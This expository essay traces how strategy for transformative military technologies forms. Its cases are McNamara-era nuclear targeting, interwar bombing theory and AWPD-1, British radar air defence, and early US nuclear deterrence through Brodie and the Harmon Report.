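# How national security strategy for transformative technologies takes shape: crises, planning and the historical record

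## What is a strategy for a new technology, and where can it come from?

A transformative technology changes what states can do to one another so much that their existing military plans no longer fit. The long-range bomber did this between the world wars, as did the atomic bomb after 1945. Missiles, biological weapons and cyber operations have raised the same problem, and officials now discuss artificial intelligence in similar terms. A government that acquires such a technology has to decide whom to threaten with it, when to use it, how much of it to buy and how much to say about it in public. Its strategy is its working idea of how to use the means it has, including force, to achieve its political goals.

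The political scientist Barry Posen has a shorter definition: a state's "theory about how it can best 'cause' security for itself". Nearly every major recent study cites it, according to *What Is Grand Strategy?*, a survey of the field in the *Texas National Security Review*. Posen was defining grand strategy, which includes economic and diplomatic means as well as military ones. A strategy for one weapon is narrower, but the word "theory" fits both, because either can be wrong, go untested for decades, or have supporters in one part of a government and none in another.

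Historians and political scientists disagree about where such theories come from. Some point to crises, which frighten governments into developing them. Others credit analysts who worked the problem out in advance. A third group points to the armed services' habit of fitting new weapons into existing missions. Part of the disagreement is about the word "strategy", which covers several things that can change at different times.

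### Ideas, declarations, war plans and forces

Nina Silove, whose typology *What Is Grand Strategy?* summarises, found that scholars use the term for detailed plans, for general principles and for patterns of behaviour, and that each use calls for its own kind of evidence. For nuclear weapons the historian Njolstad (1994), in *In Search of Superiority*, cuts the matter differently, into what a government declares, what it acquires, how it plans to employ its weapons and how it deploys them. With one addition at the front, and deployment folded into acquisition, his scheme gives four things to keep apart:

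- Ideas in circulation: proposals that analysts, officers or officials have written down and no government has yet adopted.
- Declaratory policy: what a government says in public about when and how it would use a weapon.
- War plans: the operational instructions that forces would carry out.
- The forces bought: the weapons, bases and command systems that a government actually pays for.

Doctrine is settled guidance on how to use or withhold a capability. It can appear in a public speech or a secret plan, and the two may differ.

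The United States in the 1960s shows how far these can differ, but the example requires a few terms. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the expected harm to the attacker exceed the expected gain. Expected harm depends on both how bad the retaliation would be and how likely the attacker thinks it is, so a terrible threat that nobody believes may deter less than a moderate, credible one. A first strike opens a nuclear exchange, typically to try to destroy the other side's weapons before they are launched. A second strike is the reply, and a state has a second-strike capability if enough of its forces would survive the first attack to inflict unacceptable damage in return. Counterforce targeting aims at an opponent's weapons and military forces, while countervalue targeting, as Trachtenberg (2023) explains the term, aims at "soft targets" such as urban areas and industry. Njolstad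 points out that counterforce requires exactly the same weapons whether a state means to strike first or second. An opponent watching them accumulate therefore has no objective way to tell which kind of strike the state intends.

In May 1962 Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense, told European allies that in a nuclear war the main objective should be to destroy the enemy's forces, not its civilian population. A new version of the US nuclear war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), came into force that autumn. Under this version, SIOP-63, planners aimed only 18 percent of the weapons at cities and industry, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ups and Downs of Counterforce*. *Assured Destruction*, a chapter of the book *The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy*, describes an abrupt move from avoiding cities to threatening them with certain destruction. Air & Space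 Forces Magazine dates McNamara's switch to December 1963 and the public announcement to February 1965. The new standard, according to the magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*, was that the United States should be able to survive a surprise Soviet attack and still destroy half of Soviet industrial capacity and 20 to 25 percent of the population.

Njolstad finds that American war plans stayed essentially the same between 1962 and 1968, and in 1968 only 7 percent of American intercontinental missiles had countervalue targets. Documents declassified after he wrote support this finding. Burr (2005), in *The Nixon Administration, the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options*, concludes from them that SIOP-63 set the pattern for American nuclear war plans until the mid-1970s. In 1971 the president still had five attack options, three of them pre-emptive, meaning that he would order them on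 warning of an imminent Soviet attack. The narrowest of the three called for about 3,200 bombs and warheads against 1,700 installations. National Security Archive (2018) notes that pre-emption had remained an option even though a general had told President Kennedy at a 1963 briefing that nothing could save the country from unacceptable damage.

Destroying a quarter of the Soviet population took only a small part of the stockpile, as Njolstad observes, so the United States could aim the rest at airfields and silos without contradicting its public doctrine. McNamara acknowledged, less publicly, that the United States also targeted Soviet military capabilities, as Payne (2023) records in *Deterrence via Intentional Civilian Targeting*. He may have had a bureaucratic reason for leaving the targeting plan alone. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote that McNamara thought it easier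 to control what the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's nuclear bomber and missile command, bought if he did not also challenge its targeting.

The new doctrine did affect purchases. William Kaufmann, an analyst who advised McNamara, recalled in 1996 that McNamara kept asking him "What's the ceiling on this thing?", and assured destruction supplied one. By 1967–68 the numerical build-up had stopped, with 1,000 Minuteman missiles in the force, and McNamara had cancelled a warhead designed to destroy hardened targets. The National Security Archive, however, stresses how deeply the older aim of limiting damage to the United States shaped the arsenal's size and capabilities. The two accounts are probably compatible. According to Njolstad, the Kennedy administration authorised the 1,000 missiles while the doctrine of sparing cities still stood, so the older aim would explain how the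 force grew so large, and assured destruction would explain why it stopped growing.

American strategy therefore changed at several different times: in McNamara's mind in 1963, in public in 1965, in the size of the force around 1967, and in the war plan in 1974–75. The last date matters because the forces may have been able to do little except carry out the existing plan. A Pentagon study for the Nixon administration, which Burr describes, judged that American command centres had a good capability to execute a preplanned attack but lacked what a limited nuclear war would require. McNamara, however, was confident that in a real war he and the president could have improvised an attack without relying on the SIOP's options.

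### Deliberate and emergent strategy

The usual terms for the dispute over origins come from business studies. Mintzberg and Waters (1985) described deliberate and emergent strategies as two ends of a continuum. An organisation forms a fully deliberate strategy in advance and carries it out as intended, while a fully emergent one builds up from successive decisions and lessons without anyone designing it. Real strategies lie somewhere between, and they named eight types. Some of these correspond rather well to positions in the quarrel among historians of war. A planned strategy starts as a formal plan at the top. An imposed strategy is forced on an organisation by outside circumstances, which is roughly what people mean when they say that a crisis made policy. An unconnected strategy develops in one part of an organisation that goes its own way, as an air force or a navy sometimes does.

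Mintzberg later argued to planners, in *Rethinking Strategic Planning Part II*, that there is no technique for creating a strategy, because strategies come from synthesis, which analysis does not produce. He said that companies' "strategic planning" was really "strategic programming", or spelling out the consequences of a strategy that somebody had already arrived at by other means.

Popescu (2017), in *Emergent Strategy and Grand Strategy*, applied the distinction to American foreign policy. He studied eight presidential administrations from Truman to Obama, using archives and interviews with senior officials, and concluded that learning sometimes produced better results than a long-term design. He advised presidents to expect early mistakes and to put learning from them ahead of sticking to a plan.

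There is still a good case for planning. Missiles, submarines and alliances take years to build, and governments have to choose among them before events show which choice was right. The Claremont Review of Books objected in its review of Popescu's book that a focus on events is a poor guide to procurement, alliances or setting priorities. Officials have also seen the drawbacks of reacting to events. When John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, presented the administration's defence policy in 1954, he wanted a long-term plan to replace "emergency action, imposed on us by our enemies", as Teaching American History's *Observations on Massive Retaliation* summarises his speech. Dulles drew this contrast between crisis and planning himself, and he had an interest in presenting his own policy as the planned one.

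A subtler argument is that learning depends on having a plan. Leaders interpret events with the concepts they already hold, and they notice that something has gone wrong because it departs from what they expected. The Claremont reviewer's example is the split between China and the Soviet Union, perhaps the great strategic surprise of the 1960s, which American officials absorbed into the existing policy of containing communism. If this is right, a record full of adaptation is not evidence against planning, because the plan supplied the coherence that made adaptation possible. Popescu does not really dispute this. He wrote in a shorter piece, *It's Too Soon For America To Kill Its Grand Strategy*, that grand strategy and emergent strategy "work best in tandem".

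The strongest criticism of the book concerns its method. In *Does Grand Strategy Matter?*, Kirss (2018) thinks that Popescu comes close to attacking a straw man, because no defender of planning forbids all adjustment. He also doubts that anyone can reliably judge whether a foreign policy succeeded. The war in Afghanistan, for example, cost a great deal and brought little strategic benefit, but when Kirss wrote it had also kept the country from becoming a new base for attacks on the United States. Popescu largely fails to control for other causes, such as domestic politics, the balance of power and the state of military technology. He classes Truman's approach as mainly emergent, but Kirss asks what a planned version would have looked like and whether it would have turned out differently. Finally, Popescu relies on formal documents such as the National Security Strategy, a public statement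 that each administration must give Congress. According to Kirss, it mainly influences what the armed forces buy and has little effect on how they plan to operate.

Some of these complaints don't apply when the question is where a strategy came from rather than whether it succeeded. A historian can trace the origins of assured destruction without deciding whether it was a good policy. The complaints about missing counterfactuals and about formal documents still apply in full. The McNamara episode shows why the complaint about formal documents is serious. A historian who had only the public statements would have concluded that American targeting changed radically in 1965, when the targets had barely changed.

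### Organisational routine

When strategy comes from crisis or planning, someone at the top is assumed to be choosing it. But armed services also generate strategy, whether or not anyone asks for it, because their procedures, training, equipment and careers are built around particular missions. For example, in January 1969 officers briefed President Nixon on SIOP-4, a nuclear war plan that revised SIOP-64, which was itself an update of SIOP-63. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger were startled by the size of the attacks and wanted smaller options. The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied in a report that the plan was fine and that changing it would weaken it. Burr finds that months of White House pressure produced few results.

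Out of routine, a military service can also turn a new idea to old uses. McNamara intended the policy of sparing cities to limit a war. The Air Force began to treat it as a formula for sizing its forces, since there were always more Soviet weapons to aim at, and sent him a stream of requests for missiles and a new bomber. Njolstad lists this among McNamara's reasons for abandoning the policy. Simon Reich and Peter Dombrowski, whose book Kirss also reviews, use the present-day US Navy to argue more generally that what a fleet does from day to day follows operational demands that no grand strategy anticipated. Kirss finds their theory underdeveloped because they do not say clearly where the conflict with strategy lies or how it unfolds inside the bureaucracy. Scholars also disagree about who can change a service's habits. Posen looks to civilians who intervene from outside, and Stephen Rosen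 to officers who promote reform from within. The air forces of the 1930s provide good evidence on this dispute.

Structural realists, who explain what states do by the distribution of power among them, think this distribution also determines strategy, and that speeches, studies and even crises have little influence. *What Is Grand Strategy?* answers that such theories explain very little, because a state facing a rising rival may attack it, cooperate with it or retrench, and the balance of power alone does not settle which. That seems right, and it leaves real choices for events, plans and routines to explain. The realist view is still a useful caution in cases where several states in similar positions arrived at similar doctrines.

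### Five tests

The three explanations predict different things about dates, documents and content, so it is possible to put the same five questions to every case.

1. Did the idea exist before the event? A worked-out proposal with an earlier date cannot be the event's creation. Someone who knew only that the Cuban missile crisis came in October 1962 and McNamara's switch in December 1963 might credit Cuba with the whole change, but Njolstad traces his doubts about the earlier strategy to the summer of 1962. The test is easy to pass too cheaply, though. Research institutes produce so many proposals that a diligent historian can find a forerunner for almost anything, and it should count for more if the proposal was detailed and had reached people near the decision.

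2. How long after the event did the government adopt it? Adoption within weeks suggests that a plan was lying ready. A gap of years leaves room for other causes. The answer depends heavily on whether one is dating the speech, the budget or the war plan.

3. Do the documents show decision-makers using the analysis? Resemblance is weak evidence. In the late 1960s the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, worked with the service on "selective nuclear operations", and these studies look very like the policy that Nixon approved in 1974. Burr could not establish that Kissinger ever learned of them. Marginal notes, requests for follow-up work and wording that carries over from a study into a directive are better signs.

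4. Did the content change, or only the urgency and the money? A crisis can double a budget and leave every target where it was. New labels mislead in the same way. When Nixon's first defense secretary, Melvin Laird, replaced "assured destruction" with "strategic sufficiency" in March 1971, the change was one of terminology only, in Njolstad's judgement.

5. What would probably have happened without the event? No document can answer this directly. The best substitutes are trends already under way, decisions already on the calendar, and comparable states that did not suffer the same shock.

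The answers are most informative in combination. If a proposal was complete before a crisis, had stalled for lack of support, and passed soon after the crisis with its content intact, the crisis explains the timing and the earlier planning explains the substance. Theories of how shocks open the way for existing proposals predict this pattern. If officials drafted something after the crisis that no earlier paper contained, the crisis may also explain the substance. If targets and missions stayed the same while spending rose, routine is the likelier explanation, whatever leaders were saying at the time.

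### Limits of the evidence

Secrecy affects the war plans most, and they are the part of the record where the answer may differ most from the public story. Officials declassified the few substantive documents on SIOP-62, the first integrated plan, then reclassified them, released them again and closed them once more, by which time researchers had copied the key items. Burr judges that more about the SIOP remains unknown than known. The released files are also an uneven sample, because agencies withhold target lists and weapon assignments far more readily than policy discussions. A historian working from them will tend to see much of the argument and little of what forces would have done, which probably makes the analysts look more influential than they were.

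Participants' recollections fill some of the gaps, but they can be unreliable. Kaufmann told his story about the ceiling some thirty years after the conversations it describes. Former officials have reasons to remember improvisation as foresight, and former analysts have reasons to remember having more influence than they did. Papers written at the time can be slanted too. Burr thinks Kissinger coined "sufficiency" partly to make the new administration's strategy look innovative and moderate.

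Selection bias is harder to correct for than either of these. Historians write about crises that had consequences and plans that governments adopted. To know whether crises cause strategic change, a researcher would also need to study crises after which nothing changed, changes that came in quiet years, and proposals that went unadopted through repeated crises. Few people have had reason to collect these cases. The RAND and Air Force studies of selective strikes are known today largely because American policy later moved toward what they recommended. An equally careful study that recommended something else would be much harder to find.

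## How well did air power theory planned between the wars hold up?

The bomber is the clearest case of officers writing doctrine for a weapon before they had much experience with it. Strategic bombing means attacking an enemy's cities and industry rather than its armies in the field. Air forces had tried it in the First World War, but with few aircraft and small bombs. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report*, from an official American inquiry into the later bombing of Germany, says that aircraft in the first war could give little more than "occasional brilliant assistance". For twenty years after 1918, advocates and critics of the bomber based their arguments on a handful of raids.

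The German air raids of the First World War had affected British politics more than production. In 1917, after airships and Gotha bombers attacked London and the public complained about the defences, the cabinet asked Jan Smuts, a South African general, to investigate. He reported that air attack might one day become the main form of war. Within months the government had created an Air Ministry and then the Royal Air Force (RAF). Because raids by a few dozen aircraft had led Britain to reorganise its armed forces, it was easy to conclude that a few thousand could bring down a government.

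### Douhet and the industrial web

Giulio Douhet, an Italian officer who had spent a year in prison for criticising his army's conduct of the war, published *The Command of the Air* in 1921. He reasoned that aircraft can fly over armies, so a front line no longer protects the country behind it. Defending fighters cannot be everywhere, and the attacker picks the time and place. Douhet concluded that a state should spend its money on an independent fleet of bombers, accompanied by heavily armed "battle planes" to drive off interceptors. The fleet would first win command of the air by destroying the enemy's airfields and aircraft factories. It would then bomb cities until the inhabitants lost the will to resist.

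Douhet's theory could work only if bombers found their targets, enough bombers survived the trip, and bombed civilians turned against their own government rather than the enemy. He had little evidence for any of these assumptions, and least for the one about civilians.

American airmen produced a more careful version. The Air Corps, a branch of the US Army, had no official doctrine of its own, so it relied on the lectures at its Tactical School. Haywood Hansell taught there and later helped to write the American air war plan, so he was unusually well informed but not impartial. His *Integrating Strategy, Air Doctrines, and War Plans* sets out the school's reasoning. The school held that a modern state depends on a few large systems, such as electric power, railways and fuel, to supply its forces and keep its people alive. Each system had critical points whose loss would stop the rest, and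 massed bomber formations could reach and hit those points without unacceptable losses. Destroying the right ones would therefore weaken an industrial nation fatally and might win the war. If the enemy still fought on, the air force could attack cities as a last resort, preferably by making them uninhabitable.

Later writers call this the industrial web theory, although *The Strategic Triangle*, published by From Balloons to Drones, argues that the name is too narrow because the instructors also tried to connect damage to industry with effects on the army and the population. They had more trouble explaining how the damage would cause those effects. The abstract of *Lectures of the Air Corps Tactical School*, an edition of the texts, nevertheless says the school was original in its causal logic. That seems fair, because the school set out a chain of claims in which specific steps could prove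 wrong, rather than a prophecy like Douhet's.

Several steps in the theory rested on convenient substitutes for evidence. The War Department forbade the school to study foreign countries, so the instructors analysed the United States and assumed that other industrial nations were much the same. They judged electric power to be the most important part of the industrial system. They also studied New York and concluded that very few hits on water conduits, pumping stations, bridges and rail lines could make the city unlivable. They estimated bombing accuracy from peacetime practice in daylight, against targets the crews could see.

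The school's lecturers were particularly optimistic about outpacing repairs, and thought that any competent air force "should be able to destroy faster than replacement could be effected". *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official American history, explains why this is harder than it sounds. Planners may know how much steel a country makes and how many mills bombers can wreck, but they also need to know how much of the lost steel the country will miss. It may have idle plants, stocks of finished metal and civilian uses that it can cut. If the damage takes a year to affect the front, the enemy can also spend that year adapting.

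The belief that bombers would get through was more reasonable when the school adopted it than it looks now. In 1932 bombers were about as fast as fighters, and without radar defenders had little warning. By 1940 fighters were faster and defenders had radar, but the doctrine did not yet reflect these changes. Hansell says that some instructors wanted long-range escort fighters, but fighter specialists persuaded them that an aircraft with enough fuel to accompany bombers would be too large and heavy to beat a short-range interceptor. Bomber officers therefore relied on more guns and tighter formations. As a bomber officer, Hansell had an interest in blaming the fighter specialists, but their technical objection was a serious one at the time.

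### The air war plan of August 1941

On 9 July 1941, about two weeks after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, President Roosevelt asked his secretaries of war and the navy what the United States would have to produce to defeat its potential enemies. Army planners would normally have supplied the aircraft figures, but Lieutenant Colonel Clayton Bissell suggested that the airmen write their own annex, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Prescient Planners of AWPD-1*. Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, gave the work to Harold George, Kenneth Walker, Laurence Kuter and Hansell, all former Tactical School instructors.

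They started on 4 August and finished on the 11th, and they had the plan in final form the next day, as *The Air Corps Prepares for War, 1939-41*, a chapter of the official history, records. AWPD-1, named after the Air War Plans Division, was in substance a strategy for beating Germany from the air. The four men listed 154 targets:

- 50 power plants and switching stations
- 47 rail yards, bridges and canal locks
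- 27 synthetic oil plants
- 30 aircraft, aluminium and magnesium factories

The planners made the German air force an "intermediate objective" to defeat before attacking the other targets. They thought six months of undivided effort at full strength might make an invasion unnecessary, but they also provided aircraft to support one.

The planners calculated the size of the force by working out how many bombs would give a 90 percent chance of the hits they needed on each target. If a single bomb has a 1 percent chance of hitting, about 230 bombs give a 90 percent chance of at least one hit. The planners then assumed that bombing would be two and a quarter times less accurate in combat than in practice. If that means misses two and a quarter times as wide, the bombs scatter over about five times the area, and the same target takes more than 1,100 bombs. The result depended heavily on this assumed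 loss of accuracy, which nobody had measured. The planners added allowances for losses and aborted flights, assumed from weather records that crews could fly five missions a month, and spread the work over six months. After the war, the air force founded RAND partly to do this kind of reasoning.

The plan called for 98 bomber groups with 6,834 aircraft for the offensive against Germany. (Hansell's totals are higher because he counts reserves and other theatres.) Only 30 of those groups would fly bombers already in production. Another 24 would fly the B-29 or B-32, and 44 would fly a bomber with a radius of 4,000 miles, included in case Britain fell and its airfields were lost. In 1940 the Army had received 61 four-engined bombers.

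This case is an unusually clear example of an idea that existed before the event, which was the first of the tests set out earlier. The plan appeared in August 1941 because the president asked for one, but its four authors had been teaching its contents for years. They also had an institutional reason to write it as they did, since an air force that could win a war by itself had a claim to independence. Hansell calls General George Marshall's approval of the plan the moment of the US Air Force's conception. The Joint Board of the Army and Navy forwarded the plan with a reminder that, almost invariably, "only land armies can finally win wars".

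When the planners wrote AWPD-1, they already had some evidence that unescorted daylight bombing led to heavy losses. In December 1939 German fighters had shot down 12 of 22 British bombers near Wilhelmshaven, and in 1940 the Luftwaffe, the German air force, had suffered heavily over England. The official history notes that AWPD-1 judged deep daylight raids feasible "in spite of earlier German and English experience", because American bombers would fly higher and faster, in larger numbers and with better guns. AWPD-1 did recommend starting work at once on an escort aircraft, which the planners pictured as heavily armed and armoured, rather like Douhet's battle plane.

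### Bombing in practice

The British had turned to night bombing to avoid losses of this kind, and for a long time they did not know how badly it was going because returning crews reported success. During 1941 the RAF began fitting bombers with cameras that took a picture when the bombs dropped, and Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had a civil servant named David Bensusan-Butt compare 633 of the photographs with the crews' claims. Butt reported on 18 August 1941, six days after the Americans finished AWPD-1. Of the aircraft that claimed to have attacked their target in June and July, only one in three had come within five miles of it, as War on the Rocks' *Aerial Bombardment and Hitting the Broad Side of a Barn* recounts. The figure was one in ten over the industrial Ruhr and one in fifteen with a new moon. A circle five miles in radius covers nearly 80 square miles, so even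 the aircraft counted as reaching their target could have been miles away from it.

Butt's findings concerned British crews bombing at night, so they did not directly refute American plans for daylight bombing. But they made it very hard to argue that Bomber Command, the RAF's bomber force, was hitting particular factories. In February 1942 the Air Ministry told Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. Under this policy, known as area bombing, crews were to aim at built-up areas, which they could find.

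The Butt Report is unlikely to have been the origin of that policy. On 31 July 1941, before Butt reported, the British chiefs of staff signed a strategic review that proposed bombing transport centres and the surrounding industrial districts to weaken Germany's ability and will to resist. The American chiefs objected to its apparent emphasis on civilian morale. Hugh Trenchard, who led the RAF through the 1920s, had made the enemy's will central to its thinking long before. Butt's report removed the main alternative to this old idea but gave no evidence that the idea was right. As War on the Rocks points out, nobody quite knew what damaging German morale meant or how it would produce victory. British morale had apparently survived the German bombing of 1940–41 rather well.

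The report also made better navigation more urgent. A radio aid called Gee came into use in 1942, but Canada's official history puts its built-in error at a diamond three to four miles long and half a mile wide. On a later raid on Berlin, according to the same history, only five of 468 plotted photographs fell within three miles of the aiming point, though the bombs still destroyed more than 2,000 houses and 13 industrial works. In November 1943 Bomber Command's chief, Arthur Harris, still thought that with American help he could wreck Berlin for the loss of 400 to 500 aircraft, and that this would defeat Germany. Bomber Command lost about 500 aircraft in the winter campaign, without American help on the scale he wanted, and Germany fought on.

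The Americans tested their own theory most severely at Schweinfurt, a town that made a large share of Germany's ball bearings. The target fit the logic of AWPD-1 because nearly every machine needs bearings and few factories make them, although bearings were not one of the plan's target systems. The first raid, on 17 August 1943, was half of a double strike meant to divide the defenders. Fog delayed part of the force for three hours, which gave German fighters time to land, refuel and attack again, according to Fairchild Air Force Base. The Americans lost 60 bombers that day. The National WWII Museum's *"Black Thursday" October 14, 1943* reports that bearing production fell by 40 percent but recovered quickly.

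The second raid on Schweinfurt came on 14 October. The escort fighters turned back at the German border, and 291 bombers went on alone. German defences shot down 60 of them, and another 17 crashed in England or were scrapped, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Black Thursday*. A further 121 needed repairs, so fewer than 100 came home undamaged. American crews had to complete 25 missions. To have even odds of surviving that many, a crew needs a loss rate below about 2.7 percent a mission, and the rate at Schweinfurt was more than 20 percent.

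These raids undermined two parts of the theory. Massed formations could not defend themselves without unacceptable losses, and the Germans could repair or work around a critical point faster than bombers could return to it. American commanders fundamentally corrected only the first problem. They largely suspended deep raids until early 1944, when P-51 Mustang fighters with disposable fuel tanks could escort the bombers the whole way. Here too the shock seems to have added urgency to a change already under way. Arnold had demanded a long-range escort in June 1943, and the first group of Mustangs reached England within weeks of the October raid, too soon to have been a response to it. The heavily armed escort that AWPD-1 recommended had failed by then. The Army Air Forces had converted some B-17s into escorts by adding guns, but they were too heavy to keep up with the other B-17s once those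 had dropped their bombs. The solution was a light fighter that carried a lot of fuel, which the specialists of the 1930s had thought impossible.

The aim of breaking German industry by daylight attacks on selected targets survived Schweinfurt, but it is still hard to say how well the theory held up. The official history calls AWPD-1 "on the whole a remarkable document", with accurate timing and a target list close to the one that the Strategic Bombing Survey favoured after the war. It also concedes that the planners' qualified faith in victory from the air alone "proved ungrounded", since the armies had to invade. The air force's own historians wrote it, and they relied on the Survey being right. The Allies never systematically attacked the German power grid, the planners' favourite target, so that part of the theory went largely untested. Hansell can therefore maintain that nobody tried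 the plan as written, with the full force attacking the full list for six months. He is correct, but the plan could work only if no other commander needed the bombers, so it was probably never going to be tried in full.

### A defence that could be rehearsed

British air defence started from much the same fear of the bomber. In the RAF's exercises of summer 1934, bombers repeatedly reached London. The Air Ministry set up a committee of scientists under Henry Tizard, which first met in January 1935. A month later, the physicist Robert Watson-Watt showed that an aircraft near Daventry reflected enough of a BBC radio signal to be detected from several miles away. By the outbreak of war, a chain of radar stations covered the eastern and southern approaches.

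Radar alone would have been little use, because fighters of the period could not stay up all day and a warning that reached a controller ten minutes late was practically useless. Hugh Dowding, who took over the new Fighter Command in July 1936, and his staff built a system for moving information. Radar stations telephoned their sightings to a filter room, where staff compared overlapping and contradictory reports and combined them into single tracks. Because the radar faced out to sea, volunteer observers followed raids by eye once they had crossed the coast. Operations rooms displayed the tracks on large map tables, and controllers at sector stations directed squadrons by radio.

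The RAF tested the last step, directing fighters to the bombers, at Biggin Hill, an airfield south of London, from August 1936, before most of the radar existed. Other aircraft played the enemy, and controllers received their positions as if from radar. A fighter that flies toward a bomber's current position will arrive behind it, so Tizard proposed a rule simple enough to use by eye. The controller drew a line between fighter and bomber, measured the angle between that line and the bomber's course, and sent the fighter off at the same angle from the other end. The line and the two courses formed an isosceles triangle, so aircraft of equal speed would meet at its tip. When the bomber turned, the controller repeated the procedure.

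Interception exercises gave clear results, because the fighter either met the bomber or missed it. The RAF could use its own bombers to stand in for German ones, since the two looked much the same on radar when approaching from the sea. It could repeat a trial a week later with a different rule, and large exercises before the war exposed muddled reports and slow telephone lines in time to fix them. The Tactical School could not run a comparable test of whether Germany would collapse without electricity, nor could Trenchard test whether Berliners would revolt.

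But the bomber theorists could have tested more than they did. Years before the Butt Report, the RAF could have sent crews to find a darkened British town at night and photographed the results. The Americans could have practised in cloud. The RAF was planning a bomber offensive even though its own interception trials at Biggin Hill gave it reason to doubt that bombers would always get through. Peacetime tests could not have answered every question behind the failures of 1941–43, but the services had little wish to ask some of the questions that tests could have answered.

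In 1940 the defence worked by day, against an enemy who kept changing his methods. Keith Park, who commanded the fighters in south-east England, identified three phases in the German attacks between 8 August and 10 September (Park 1940, *German Air Attacks on England*). The system could cope with such changes because controllers reacted to where the raids were and did not need to predict their targets. It did much less well when the Germans switched to night raids, a problem its builders had not solved. Ground controllers could bring a fighter near a bomber, but the fighter's pilot still could not see it. Douglas (1948), in *Air Operations by Fighter Command*, calls the night bomber the most urgent problem facing the defences in November 1940. Effective interception at night came only with better radar, including sets small enough to carry in a fighter.

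### Civilians or officers?

The British system is also the main example in the debate between Posen and Rosen about who changes a service's habits. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, Posen compares two theories. Organisation theory implies that armed services, left alone, resist innovation and prefer offensive doctrines, which bring them budgets and independence. Balance of power theory implies that when foreign threats grow, civilian leaders start to inspect their military's plans and force changes. Posen finds the second theory more useful across interwar Britain, France and Germany. His best British evidence is a cabinet decision of December 1937. The Air Staff still wanted to give bombers priority, but the cabinet sided with Thomas Inskip, the minister for coordinating defence, who reasoned that Britain first had to avoid losing a short war and that fighters were cheaper.

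In *Winning the Next War*, Rosen argues that scholars often overstate the role of civilian intervention. In his account, peacetime innovation starts with senior officers who develop a new theory of how to win, an idea that The Strategy Bridge's *Interwar Airpower, Grand Strategy, and Military Innovation* applies to the British and German air forces. The senior officers then create a career path that lets younger officers who practise the new way of fighting rise to command. This takes many years, so a minister who intervenes late can only speed up innovation that is already under way.

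The dates support Rosen on the content of the doctrine. By 1918, London had a network of observers, telephone lines and a central plotting table, and the RAF kept a home defence command through the 1920s. The radar trial, the Hurricane and Spitfire fighter prototypes, the founding of Fighter Command and the first Biggin Hill experiments all came before Inskip's intervention. He could choose fighters in 1937 because officers and scientists had already developed a system that made them worth having.

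Posen's theory better explains the scale of the effort. Without the growing German threat, it is hard to imagine the Treasury paying for the radar chain in 1935, and without Inskip the RAF would probably have had more bombers and fewer fighters in 1940. The threat took effect gradually, through budgets, rather than through a single shock. Tizard and Watson-Watt have little place in either theory, because they were civilians but not politicians, and they worked with the RAF instead of overruling it. Rosen's point about careers also fits the senior commanders poorly. Dowding and Park, the two officers most closely identified with the system, lost their commands in November and December 1940 despite having won the battle.

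The Tactical School fits Rosen's account of innovation better than Fighter Command does. Its commandant in the early 1930s, John Curry, shielded the faculty from a hostile War Department, the instructors developed a new theory of victory, and the four officers who wrote AWPD-1 all became generals. But the instructors' doctrine was also the offensive, independence-seeking one that Posen's organisation theory would predict, and they discounted the evidence from 1939 and 1940 that unescorted bombers would suffer heavy losses. Rosen's mechanism can explain how a service adopts a new doctrine, but it does not ensure that the doctrine is sound.

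## How did the United States arrive at nuclear deterrence between 1945 and 1954?

In August 1945 a single aircraft destroyed most of Hiroshima with one bomb. The bombing theories of the 1930s had depended on accurate aim, slow repairs and large formations getting through, all of which mattered less with the atomic bomb. In January 1954 the American secretary of state announced that the country would rely on its power to retaliate, chiefly with nuclear weapons, to prevent attacks. A scholar at Yale had written down the central idea within six months of Hiroshima. The government took eight years to adopt a version of it, which differed from his on what the weapons were for.

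### A theory of retaliation and the first war plans

The scholar Bernard Brodie wrote a chapter, *Implications for Military Policy* (Brodie, 1946), for *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), which was circulating as a restricted draft by 15 February 1946. The chapter treated the decisiveness of strategic bombing as settled, which overstated its record in Germany. Brodie thought the atomic bomb was new in its speed, since an atomic war might last a few days. Air forces could already wreck a city with ordinary explosives, but they needed a long campaign to defeat a country, which gave armies and navies time to affect the outcome.

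J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, concluded that it was a weapon for aggressors because surprise mattered so much. Brodie replied that this was true only if the attacker had no reason to fear retaliation. A state that destroyed its enemy's cities and lost its own a few days later would have gained nothing worth the loss. A good chance of retaliation, or the attacker's belief that there was one, would be enough to deter an attack. If an aggressor's loss from having its cities destroyed would be a hundred times its gain from victory, any chance of retaliation above about 1 percent makes the expected loss from attacking greater than the expected gain.

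Brodie wrote that the military establishment had existed mainly to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them". He argued that the first step was to guarantee that the United States could still hit back after an attack, which meant making its striking force less vulnerable. Having more bombs than the enemy would matter comparatively little. His argument contains most of the later theory of second-strike capability, but it left open how to protect the force. RAND's studies took up that problem in the 1950s.

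He also complained that American officers had given no public sign of thinking in atomic terms, and their plans support his complaint. *The Early War Plans*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes an early postwar plan called Pincher, which proposed using Britain as the main base, building up forces gradually, blockading the Soviet Union and bombing its war-making capacity with atomic weapons. Planners thought the most critical targets lay around Moscow and in the Caucasus, but they had too little intelligence for a detailed target list. The Joint Chiefs of Staff never formally approved Pincher but let planners use it. The plan gave atomic bombs the same role that AWPD-1 had given conventional ones.

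The planners had a better excuse than Brodie allowed. His argument depends on the fear of retaliation, but no country could retaliate against the United States with atomic weapons until 1949. The early bombs were also too weak and too few to decide a war at once. In *How States Muddle Through Deterrence Strategy*, a master's thesis very critical of later American policy, Murphy (2024) accepts that an atomic offensive in these years would have resembled the bombing of the Second World War with more powerful bombs.

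The *Harmon Report* (1949), prepared for the Joint Chiefs by a committee of military officers, concluded that the planned atomic offensive would not by itself make the Soviet Union capitulate. The committee expected the bombing to confirm Soviet propaganda in the minds of most Soviet citizens and increase their will to fight. But it also expected a psychological crisis that Allied forces could exploit if they moved quickly.

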